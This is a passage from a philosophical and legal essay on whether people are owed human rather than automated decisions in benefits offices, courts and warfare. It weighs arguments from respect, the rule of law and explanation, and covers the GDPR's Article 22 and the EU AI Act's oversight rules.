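The third step is more open to dispute. Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she thinks they lack self-consciousness, emotion, and the shared vulnerability that helps one person understand what prison or illness would mean to another. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots useful in war would have to tell combatants from civilians and respond properly when people blame them. We could not tell from such a machine's accuracy whether it appreciated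 moral reasons or just sorted people correctly and adjusted its behaviour after criticism. Susienka also replies that even a machine able to bear moral weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. A doctor, for example, has taken on a duty to her patient, and it is not obvious that she may pass it to something outside that relationship.

One of her supporting arguments is weak. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and adds that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". If that were true, a doctor could tell a smoker nothing about his risk of cancer. Human officials also generalise from past cases, and a benefits machine that reads a woman's payslips is using facts about her. The woman has a better complaint if nobody asked whether anything else about her mattered.

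### Killing without reasons

Similar arguments appeared earlier in the debate over weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) called for an international ban on these weapons. He argued that people, armies and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined "in each and every case" that the force is legitimate. His reason, quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) in *Programmed to Obey*, is that human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice. On this view, a process without human judgement cannot do justice, however good its results.

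Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, raised many objections to autonomous weapons in 2013 and called for national moratoria, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Heyns (2017) later pointed out that humans would remain in a "wider" loop while a computer determined whom to attack and when. He feared that machines would not hold back, as soldiers sometimes do, when an attack would be lawful but awful. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would kill people whom soldiers would have spared. This part of his case is instrumental because it depends on how many people would die.

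In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two objections. The first is a prediction that machines will make moral mistakes, because nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules for them to follow. The second would apply even to a machine that always did what a good soldier would do, because the machine would not act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets, yet something seems wrong with his killing, and with an army that knowingly sends him. They also imagine a sociopath who hates nobody but cannot be moved by moral reasons. A machine resembles the sociopath, and they think it should make us uneasy in the same way.

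Two of the three later acknowledged a weakness in this argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. The example of the sociopath suggests that having no bad motives is not enough, but it doesn't show that the machine is worse than a hateful soldier, only that it is worse than a conscientious one.

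Skerker and colleagues suggest a different source for the unease. On their account, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a life and decide whether to take it. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so it cannot hold the resulting permission to attack, and a commander cannot transfer that permission to it. This would explain how even an accurate weapon could wrong the soldiers it kills. The account is hard to extend to benefit claimants, who have made no comparable agreement with the office.

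### The power to hold fire

The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that they will obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. They draw on a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature, and he did not fire.

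The law allowed Orwell to shoot but did not require it. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this freedom is central to the laws of war, which permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them. They also connect this freedom with dignity, because people need to believe that their future is not already decided in order to live a dignified life. A soldier facing a human attacker can hope to be spared, whether from compassion or "even due to sheer whim", but once a machine replaces the attacker, nobody is left who might relent.

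The mention of whim raises a problem. Suppose engineers programmed a weapon to spare one in a hundred lawful targets at random. The outcome would no longer be fixed, and every target could hope, but it is hard to see how this would treat anyone with more respect. Orwell's choice seems valuable because he saw the man as a person and responded to that. If so, an open outcome matters less than having someone grasp what the decision means for the person it affects, as Susienka describes.

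The two accounts require very different things of the human in the loop. Shany and Shereshevsky require only the formal ability to choose. A soldier who nearly always defers to a machine's recommendations still has this ability, as do soldiers under heavy pressure from their comrades. A benefits reviewer with three minutes and a "reject" button would have it too, but Susienka would say that this reviewer gives the claimant almost nothing.

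The argument from choice is also weaker where the law leaves officials no choice. An official is not allowed to pay a claimant whose income is over the limit, however much he pities her. But he has some freedom in deciding whether she had "good reason" to miss an appointment, and it may be worth having a person make that decision who could let the matter go.

### Learning to see people better

A judge who meets defendants may also learn something from them. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that people can get better at seeing one another justly. Non-autistic parents, for example, may gradually learn to understand an autistic child's gestures. Van Grunsven thinks law can improve in a similar way and teach the public as it does. The Americans with Disabilities Act required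 employers to provide reasonable adjustments, which helped other workers get used to seeing disabled people as colleagues.

She fears that AI would slow this progress. A system trained on past rulings tends to repeat past judges' views of people, whereas human judges mature and younger ones eventually replace them. Judges who rarely meet defendants also have fewer chances to notice that a legal category does not fit a particular person.

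This is mostly an instrumental argument about how law develops, but it shows a limit of the equal-performance test. A test that takes present standards for granted cannot detect a failure to improve them. If American courts in 1950 had tested a machine against the best judges of the day and it had matched them in every case, it would have made no extra errors by the standards of the time, even where those judges failed to see black or disabled people as full persons.

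Van Grunsven does not claim that human judges see people well. Employers won 92% of court cases under the disabilities act in the ten years after it took effect, which she regards as a setback for the visibility the law had given disabled people. She tentatively suggests that AI could help by pointing out likely bias for a judge to reconsider. Legislators and appeal judges can also revise the law without deciding every case, as long as they hear from people who have met those it affects.

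### Officials who do not look

A tired clerk may refuse a claim without thinking about the claimant. On Susienka's account, he fails to respect her just as the machine does, so the office may seem to lose nothing by replacing him with the machine.

Unlike a machine, the clerk could have considered her, and he should have. She can demand that he look again, and his manager can give him fewer files. His failure is a reason to change his job, much as a doctor's rudeness is a reason to train doctors rather than to stop patients from seeing them. But an office that doesn't intend to give its clerks more time can't rely on this answer, because its actual clerks would still lack the time to consider each person.

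If the office reviewed only 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, its 500 hours would allow half an hour on each instead of three minutes. Susienka's argument covers only grave decisions, and few people would feel slighted because a machine had correctly paid them. The office could therefore let the machine pay the straightforward claims and have someone properly consider the refusals that would leave a person without money for rent or food. These are not necessarily the claims on which the machine's output is least certain, since a refusal can be clearly correct under the rules and still be a disaster for the person who receives it.

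### Mines and mandatory sentences

If it is wrong to kill or punish someone whom nobody has considered, some older practices look wrong too, such as laying landmines, which kill whoever steps on them. Sparrow discusses such comparisons in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, what we do to an enemy "should manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". When a robot selects a target, nobody seems to decide whether that person should live or die.

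But the robot may be only the tool an officer uses to kill him. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably does not know whom she will kill. Nobody could know whom a mine will kill, because that depends on who comes along. Sparrow concludes that if these weapons allow a relationship of respect, robots may too. He adds that the comparison could equally make people more uneasy about mines.

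Purves and colleagues distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary mines because only the weapons choose among people. This has the awkward implication that a mine able to recognise and spare civilians would be open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. They accept this, but add that the lives saved might outweigh the objection.

Rigid sentencing rules raise the same problem without any weapon. The US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 had federal judges work out sentences from a grid so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply it. Van Grunsven quotes the legal scholar Andrea Roth's remark that this arguably reduced judges to "sentencing machines", and sees it as an early case of the same problem. That seems consistent, because the wrong on this view is that nobody considers the individual, and a rigid procedure can cause that without AI.

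A fixed rule need not be disrespectful. A published income limit lets claimants check whether they qualify and protects them from an official's prejudices. A person can also feel the moral weight of a decision that a rule has already settled. A judge who must impose a mandatory life sentence can still listen to the defendant, tell him the sentence in person, and say openly if she thinks the law too harsh. Something would be missing if the court emailed him the same sentence. Susienka thinks such encounters also matter to everyone else, because people who have to apply a law to someone are more likely to keep asking whether it is a good law.

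### Accuracy as a form of respect

An office might reply that it respects claimants by getting their claims right. The machine in the Microsoft study diagnosed very hard cases far more accurately than physicians did. It is hard to see how a physician would respect her patient by ignoring such a machine and making a misdiagnosis more likely.

Skerker and colleagues report that Purves and Jenkins once argued that if machines were much better than soldiers at sparing civilians, using them could show more respect by Nagel's own standard. Sparrow answered that this argument covers only the people the weapon spares and leaves out those it kills. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend such weapons, working from just war theory's assumptions about individual rights rather than simply adding up the benefits. People who don't decide by counting lives can therefore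 favour the machine too.

Taking care over someone's case is surely part of respecting them, and choosing an accurate method is part of taking care. But care may also require paying attention to the person. Parents who send a sick child to the best hospital have chosen well, but we would think it odd if they then took no interest in what happened to her. Accuracy and attention usually don't conflict, since a doctor can use the machine and also consider the patient. They do conflict in the benefits office if considering claimants means letting officials overrule the machine and so make more mistakes. A woman who lost her rent money through such a mistake would take little comfort from hearing that the official had thought carefully about her case.

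Defenders of the argument mostly accept this. Purves and colleagues say other reasons can outweigh theirs. Shany and Shereshevsky say that weapons that dramatically reduced suffering might justify giving up human control. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option, provided we are honest about the compromise. None of them says how many extra errors respect is worth, and it is difficult to see how anyone could. Their argument still gives the office a reason to look for arrangements that avoid a choice between respect and fewer errors. For example, the official could consider each grave refusal and send doubtful cases for a second check, without having the power to overrule the machine single-handedly.

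### People who prefer the machine

Some people would rather face a machine. Susienka mentions those whom officials have repeatedly treated with prejudice, and she would not stop them from having an AI judge if they want one. This concession is important because if a defendant can choose the machine without anyone wronging him, then he is owed something more like the offer of a human judge than a human judge he cannot refuse.

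Sparrow gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such preferences. Some defenders of drones cite evidence that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which are far more destructive. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not meaningfully consented to either. Similarly, a claimant may prefer the machine because the officials are bigots. Her preference is a rational response to their bigotry, and the office should probably respect it until it gets better staff, but it does not show that the machine gives her everything she is due.

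A preference for the machine means more when the human alternative is good. A patient with a kind and competent doctor might still choose the machine because it is more accurate, or because he is embarrassed by his symptoms. Insisting that a human consider him anyway, for the sake of his dignity, would overrule his choice about his own life.

### Insults and conventions

Sparrow himself ends with a different account of the wrong, which is that using a robot may express contempt for the people it kills, even if the robot is only an officer's tool. He compares this to mutilating corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses disrespect for their humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on changing customs, but he thinks the duty to treat the dead with respect is much more fundamental. He argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill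 as profoundly disrespectful, and that this shared understanding helps make it disrespectful.

On this account, a machine's decision can insult someone even though machines feel no contempt, because the insult comes from the people who chose to use the machine. The account also makes sense of cases where the details seem arbitrary. For example, a rude gesture is rude even though it could have meant something else.

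But a wrong that depends on convention can fade. Many people once thought it cold to type a personal letter, and hardly anyone minds now. If people grew used to refusals from machines, the refusals might stop expressing disrespect, and an office that kept using machines would help bring this about. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it strong enough to support a treaty. Skerker and colleagues are less convinced. They argue that weapons such as poison gas and napalm are evil because they are cruel, which robots need not be, and that public dislike of robots needs critical examination before it counts as proof.

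People can also feel insulted for bad reasons. If men in some society thought it humiliating to be judged by a woman, that would give its courts no good reason to remove female judges. So a shared feeling of insult is not enough, and anyone who relies on it must also show that people are owed the treatment they feel denied. Sparrow's appeal to respect for humanity is meant to show this, but then much of the argument depends on that deeper duty rather than on the convention.

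The two accounts disagree about whether automated decisions would still be wrong if nobody minded them. Suppose that in fifty years everyone finds it normal for machines to pass life sentences that no human considers. If the practice is wrong only because of what it expresses, it would no longer be wrong. Susienka would say that it is still wrong and that people have stopped noticing. The first account seems right about parking fines, but it is much harder to believe that getting used to machines passing life sentences would make the practice acceptable.

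### What the decision-maker loses

Susienka thinks the person who hands over the decision also loses something. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea of "effective responsibility", the sense of having a real part in shaping one's society. Dewey thought that people develop by helping to shape their society and that democracies decay when people feel shut out. Susienka fears that officials and citizens who leave grave decisions to machines will lose the habit of moral judgement and come to think they have nothing to contribute.

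*Crimes of Dispassion* quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared in the early atomic age that people could be used "like screws in a machine", contributing to actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not have approved of. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 10,000 times fits this description fairly well, so putting a human in the loop can cause the loss it was supposed to prevent.

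Danaher would let machines take over some tragic choices, and sparing a doctor the anguish of making them may well be kind. Susienka would reply that the discomfort is part of taking such a choice seriously. They could both be right if doctors need to make enough hard decisions to maintain their judgement, but don't need to make all of them.

The loss to officials is a weak reason to keep a reviewer on every claim. Claimants should not have to put up with worse decisions so that staff can develop as moral agents. The office could also prevent much of the loss in other ways, such as having managers regularly hear appeals or meet people whose claims the machine refused.

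### The human this argument requires

The arguments from respect give different results under the four tests.

| Argument | Equal performance | Unknown presence | Inactive human | Other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing the moral weight | Survives | Survives, apart from meeting the person | A bare signature is not enough | Only if someone there considers the individual in time |
| Acting for the right reasons | Survives | Survives | A bare signature is not enough | Possibly, if a commander's reasons cover this target |
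| Freedom to choose otherwise | Survives | The freedom survives, but not the target's hope | The formal power to refuse is enough | No |
| What the decision expresses | Survives | Probably survives | Depends on what people take a signature to mean | Depends on convention |
| Learning to see people | Survives only if present standards define an error | Survives | A bare signature is not enough | Partly, through appeals and legislation |

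An official can consider a claimant's case with care even if she never learns he was involved. But Susienka also wants someone who appreciates the stakes to communicate the decision, and a hidden official cannot do that. The expressive argument probably survives when the official's presence is unknown, because mutilating a corpse is disrespectful even in secret.

Most offices would fail the inactive-human test. Susienka doubts that the power to override a machine is enough to protect people's dignity, and expects reviewers to use it rarely because of the pressure to agree. Van Grunsven borrows Roth's term "false humanization" for the mistaken belief that any human involvement makes an automated process safe. If the argument from moral weight is right, most rubber-stamping fails to respect the people it affects, and the signature makes this worse because it gives the impression that somebody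 considered them. A reviewer does meet the argument's requirement if he reads each file, understands what a refusal would do to the claimant, and is prepared to defend it to her in person, even if he never disagrees with the machine.

Someone elsewhere in the process can do this only if they consider her in particular. The manager who tested the machine approved a rule for everyone over the income limit, but did not judge the case of the woman who opened the letter. An appeals officer could do that, but only if the woman appeals. For the most serious refusals, the office could send the case to an official before the letter goes out and have him telephone her.

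## Whether courts and public offices owe people a human decision

If a bank uses an automated system to refuse a woman a loan, she can try another bank. She has no such choice when the benefits office refuses her claim or a court sends her to prison. Courts and public offices claim legitimate authority, which is a right to decide that gives people reason to accept even decisions that go against them. They may therefore owe people more than a bank does. Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision, meaning a claim to have a human make a decision about oneself, or review it with the power to change it. Some apply this right to banks as well.

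### From France in 1978 to the AI Act

France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public offices and companies could use such profiles, but not as the only basis for a decision. A European directive of 1995 required member states to adopt something like the second rule, giving people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work.

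The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting the directive. In 1990 it wrote that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, which they cannot do if an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that software can look so objective that officials give its results too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. The second reason fits the rule badly, because an official who defers to a score still takes part in the decision, so it does not rest *solely* on the machine.

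Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, replaced the directive's rule in May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Under the third, the law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not say that human review must be one of them. A parliament might therefore be able to let our benefits office leave refusals to the machine. (The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.)

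In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A German credit agency had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a public office whose reviewer approves nearly everything the machine recommends.

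By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the system's outputs and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits and those that help judges apply the law. But Article 14 does not give claimants a right to a human decision, and for most systems a human on the loop could satisfy it. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that the Act calls for someone with competence, training and authority, but nobody says who this person is.

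Article 14 does not yet bind the benefits office. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it when it amended the Act in July. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its notice *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, says the other main changes concern legal clarity and the powers of supervisory authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

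### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. Their proposals take three main forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a rule that excludes machines from certain decisions.

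The three differ greatly in how much clerk time they require. Suppose a clerk needs half an hour to settle a claim properly. The machine refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and one in ten of the people refused would appeal. If the office offered an opt-out instead, one in ten of all claimants would take it.

| Form of the right | When a person decides | What the claimant must do | Hours of work |
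|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | After the machine's refusal | Appeal | 100 |
| Opt out | Instead of the machine | Ask for a person when applying | 500 |
| Exclude machines | Always | Nothing | 5,000 |

France's 1978 rule for courts came close to the third form. So does a recital to the AI Act, which says that AI may support judges but should not replace them. In 2022 the White House proposed an opt-out "where appropriate". Article 22 of the GDPR mixes the forms, because its main rule restricts what machines may decide and its safeguards amount to a right to contest.

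An opt-out lets people who prefer the machine keep it. But if the machine decides overnight and a clerk takes four months, a claimant who is behind with her rent has no real choice. Even if she opts out, the clerk might have a language model summarise her file and draft the letter, so that a person signs a decision that a machine largely shaped. *The right to human decision* warns that such hybrids will make it harder to say which decisions are human.

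### Huq's case against the right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. In Flint, Michigan, by contrast, human decisions did worse than automation. The city had a highly effective machine for finding defective water pipes, but under pressure from residents it went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

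Huq considers decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data to make predictions. These include benefit claims, bail and parts of sentencing, but exclude much of what courts settle by trial. He points out that humans take part in all these decisions, even when a machine makes them, because someone chose what the machine would count and how. On his view, a right to a human decision is therefore about timing, because it requires a person to exercise judgement after the machine has processed the individual case. He asks what could justify this requirement.

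He finds that the usual complaints about machines apply to people too. Judges' minds are also opaque, and a defendant without legal training may find the courts as baffling as any algorithm. Officials often give no reasons at all, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Machines can be biased, but they often learn the bias from past human decisions, and engineers can at least in principle correct it mathematically. Being judged by a machine may feel degrading, but so may describing one's failings to a powerful stranger who ranks people in minutes and may simply dislike them.

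Huq concludes that the state owes people a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also protects due process, privacy and equality. The law professor Cary Coglianese, who reviewed the article for The Regulatory Review, restated this as a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision, particularly if they now wait years for a human one. He notes that eBay settles disputes with an automated tool, and that customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about public offices, because people who trade often on eBay will have more disputes and will also return more often, whatever they think of the tool.

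The argument is strong against complaints about opacity and bias, because people and machines can both have these faults and what matters is which has less of them. It is weaker against complaints about who has the right to decide. Even if pollsters could predict a country's vote more accurately than officials could count the ballots, their prediction could not make anyone president, because the voters would not have chosen. Huq could reply that voters have already chosen the parliament that set the income limit, and that the machine merely applies it. This seems right about the income limit, but less so about whether a claimant had "good reason" to miss an appointment, which parliament left for someone to judge. Huq also concedes that machines may be unsuited to fundamental choices of value.

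### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines became more accurate. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day face the same charge before other jurors, so citizens judge one another as equals. A machine cannot go on trial or lose its liberty, so it cannot judge a defendant as an equal.

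This directly answers the better-decision argument, since a machine would not be at risk of prison however good its decisions became. It also explains why a jury of ordinary people might have an authority that a panel of brilliant foreign lawyers would lack.

Many human judges and officials barely meet the requirement, though. A wealthy official will probably never claim benefits, and a judge who hears asylum cases will never seek asylum in her own country. The requirement could be loosened so that roles need only be reversible in a general way, since the official pays taxes and the judge could be arrested, but then it would have less to do with understanding the position of the person whose case is being decided.

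Role reversal might also happen when the rule is made, because the members of parliament who set the income limit are citizens who could lose their jobs and have to claim. If they bind themselves by the same rule, a machine that applies it could be a tool of self-government. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that applying a rule to a person is also an exercise of power over that person, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini deny that a soldier who targets every vehicle in an area has decided about each one. The reply is most persuasive where the rule leaves a lot to judgement, as when a jury in a criminal trial must decide whether someone acted reasonably.

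An office that took this argument seriously would have to consider whom it employs. A contractor abroad who checks British benefit claims may be careful and reduce errors, but she would not meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement because she will never be subject to such decisions herself.

### The rule of law

The rule of law might seem to be a reason to use machines as judges, because one of its main requirements is that officials apply the law as announced, so that people can plan their lives around it. Human judges do this unevenly. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the cases were assigned at random. An algorithm gives identical cases the same answer as long as its code stays the same. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds that the result matters and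 not the process, so he would in principle accept a machine as a judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do.

Tasioulas disagrees. He thinks the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and that this also affects how judges should reach decisions. He borrows Plato's contrast between two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with them and prescribes nothing until they agree. Even if both prescribed the same medicine, only the second would treat the patient as someone who can understand reasons.

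Tasioulas thinks machine judges would fall short in three ways. The first is explainability. A judge should decide as she does *because* the law requires it, and should be able to show this. Lex Machina, a program that predicts the outcome of US patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms, is reportedly more accurate than patent lawyers. But a litigant who lost because of his law firm's name would not have had the law applied to him.

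The second is answerability. A human judge can stand behind her decision, and a losing litigant may value that even while thinking her wrong. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. Tasioulas accepts that people would still answer for designing and adopting a machine, but they would answer diffusely to everyone it affected, whereas a judge answers to a particular defendant for a particular sentence.

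The third is reciprocity. In a trial, the parties argue about what the law required of them, and the judge replies to their arguments under the same law. The parties and the judge all exercise the same capacity to follow reasons, and Tasioulas thinks this is valuable even when the judge gets the answer wrong.

Tasioulas is writing about machines that replace appeal judges entirely. His points apply less well to a benefits office, where a clerk may send a standard refusal letter without discussing anything with the claimant. He replies to such comparisons that human decision-making at least makes explanation, answerability and exchange possible, so we can hope and press for them. That possibility helps claimants only if the office gives its staff more time.

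Tasioulas also does not say how much accuracy we should give up for these values. He allows that systematically wrong decisions could diminish or even destroy them, and he expects the right balance to differ between areas of law. The asylum figures show how large the loss of accuracy can be. An applicant assigned to the judge with the 5% rate may have had a hearing and a reasoned judgement from someone who took responsibility for it. But if another judge would have let him stay, it is hard to believe that the hearing made up for the refusal.

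### Reasons that match the decision

Of Tasioulas's three values, explanation has the most support in law. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a phone company that refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that this right covers only fully automated decisions, while most systems in courts assist a judge. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also covers many systems that assist. Neither law specifies why people should be able to contest decisions, so it is unclear what a good explanation must contain.

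Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, which describe how a system usually works, from specific ones, which show how it reached one output. They also distinguish faithful explanations, which give the system's actual reasons, from merely plausible ones. Both distinctions matter to the claimant whose student loan the machine counted as income. From a general explanation, she might learn that the machine compares deposits with the limit and is right 96% of the time. A merely plausible explanation might be that her income was too high. Only a specific and faithful explanation, such as "We counted £3,000 from the Student Loans Company as income," would show her the error, and she could use it to win her appeal.

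Some defenders of human judges argue that, in difficult cases, only people can give what Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. A judge who always rules for attractive litigants could write a sound opinion every time, but those opinions would not give the real reasons for the rulings. The most powerful machines seem unable to give aligned explanations, because people either cannot follow how the machines work or cannot see why the factors the machines use should matter.

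Cox replies that good human judges often cannot provide it either. In her invented case, *Primo v. Turner*, a driverless car is heading for a crowded junction. Turner hacks it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures Primo, a cyclist, who sues. Judge Hugh Mann is torn between two theories of what a judge should do here. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo as a mere means of saving others, while under the other, saving the public is a complete defence. Under each theory, the opposite ruling is an obvious and serious wrong, and the judge thinks each theory is 50% likely to be correct.

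Cox argues that since the judge has no reason to favour either ruling, he can rationally toss a coin. Suppose Turner wins the toss. If the judge mentions the coin in his opinion, he is instead ruling that the case was too close to call. That ruling is wrong under both theories, because under each the case has a clear answer. So he should write that public necessity is a complete defence and leave out the coin. He is honest in his aims and knows exactly how he decided, yet his published reasons do not explain why Turner won. Cox thinks the same can happen when a judge leans towards one theory, or breaks the tie by asking which party can better bear the loss.

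The example is artificial, and a judge who thought candour essential to his job might refuse to hide the coin. But it shows that misaligned explanations can arise without prejudice or laziness. If defenders of human judges demand complete alignment, many conscientious judges will fail to meet that standard.

They could demand less. Primo mainly needs to know that nobody bribed the judge, that his appearance didn't count against him, and that the judge thought the stated reasons might well be correct law. Judge Mann meets that standard even with his coin, and a machine that weighs the names of law firms does not. The difficulty for those who want a human is that a machine could also meet it. Altered files, like those that test for tracking, can show whether it relies on the wrong facts. A simple program that applies the income limit can report its actual calculation more reliably than a tired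 clerk can remember his. The argument from explanation therefore supports a right to a specific and faithful explanation, but does much less to show that it must come from a human. (Cox also attacks the better-decision argument, on the ground that we are often unsure what a better decision would be.)

### What the claimant can do

Everyone in this debate compares decision-makers. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that research on human oversight likewise focuses on the judge or caseworker and neglects the person they are judging.

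Some researchers do start from that person. Work on "recourse" asks what she would have to change to get a different result. A claimant might learn, for example, that she would qualify if her income were £60 a week lower. This is more useful than a bare refusal, but the paper objects that such advice takes the machine's categories for granted. If the machine wrongly counts her student loan as income, she could follow the advice by giving up the loan and leaving her course. She would get her money, and the office would record a successful claim. She would appear to have chosen freely, even though the office's mistake had closed off a future she wanted.

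The paper's remedy, "counterfactual reparation", covers more than reversing the decision. Offices would keep records of the assumptions behind their advice, let people reopen decisions, and help them resume plans they had abandoned. This claimant might get help returning to her course as well as a corrected payment. The paper also stresses that the same bad advice does more harm to people with little money and nobody knowledgeable to ask, a group that includes many benefit claimants.

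A human reviewer does not automatically help with any of this. A reviewer who corrects the loan error without explanation helps the claimant a great deal, but the claimant still doesn't know how the office reached its decision or how to challenge the next one. An adviser on her side who could read the file and speak to the office might give her more control than a second official would. Consulting claimants when the office writes the rules would give them a say in what counts as income.

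### Whether an appeal is enough

For the other-place test, the cheapest alternative to a human first decision is a human appeal, which in a benefits office can provide much of what Tasioulas wants. An appeals officer can hear the claimant's arguments, reply to them and take responsibility for the result. The claimant might have a better exchange at a half-hour appeal than with a clerk who settled her claim without speaking to her. If the officer is a citizen who could one day need benefits, the appeal also meets Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement.

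All this depends on what the appeals officer does. Cox notes that deciding a case afresh is very different from confirming that the machine worked as intended. An officer who only checks whether the machine added up the deposits correctly will uphold every refusal caused by student loans, because the sum was right and the error was in which deposits it included.

Appeals also help only the people who make them. Suppose 200 people appeal, including 90 of the 300 whom the machine wrongly refused. Even if the officer decides every appeal correctly, 210 people still go without money they were due. That is a serious failure of accuracy, but whether it is also a failure of legitimacy depends on why they did not appeal. Courts already give judgement against people who ignore a claim for an unpaid bill, and most of us accept this if the person knew about the claim and had a fair chance to answer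 it. By the same standard, the office would have to tell claimants that a machine made the decision, give them the actual reasons for it, make appeals free and simple, and keep paying existing claimants until their appeals are over. A claimant who then chose not to appeal would have little ground to say that the office had denied her a human decision. She would have strong grounds to say so if the office had sent her a one-line refusal and stopped the money the same day.

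Even a well-run appeal can come too late. A court can repay money with interest, but it cannot give back three months in jail to someone whom a machine wrongly refused bail, and an asylum seeker may not survive being sent home. In such cases a person has to review the decision before it takes effect, for example through an appeal that suspends it.

A further problem in criminal trials is that a defendant who said nothing would stay convicted if a machine gave the first verdict and humans heard only appeals. Suspending the sentence would not solve this. At an ordinary trial, he can say nothing and still be acquitted, because the state must prove its case to the court. Someone who claims benefits, by contrast, has to show that she qualifies, so asking her to challenge a refusal adds to a burden she already has.

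## Choices with no single right answer

The better-decision argument depends on our knowing which decision is better. We do know this for the income limit, since a claimant's income is either over it or not. But suppose the benefits office also has a hardship fund with £2,000 left in it, and two people apply on the last day of the year. A father of two would use the money to pay off his rent arrears so that his children could stay at their school, and a young woman would use it to finish training as an electrician. Telling the office to use whichever decision-maker chooses better does not help if nobody can say which choice is better.

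The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some choices neither option is better. Cox is more concerned with choices that may have a right answer, but one we remain unsure of even when we know all the facts. Both think such choices give humans a role that the better-decision argument overlooks.

### Options on a par

If neither applicant has the better case, it is natural to conclude that their cases are equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that this does not follow. Applied to the hardship fund, her "small improvement argument" runs like this:

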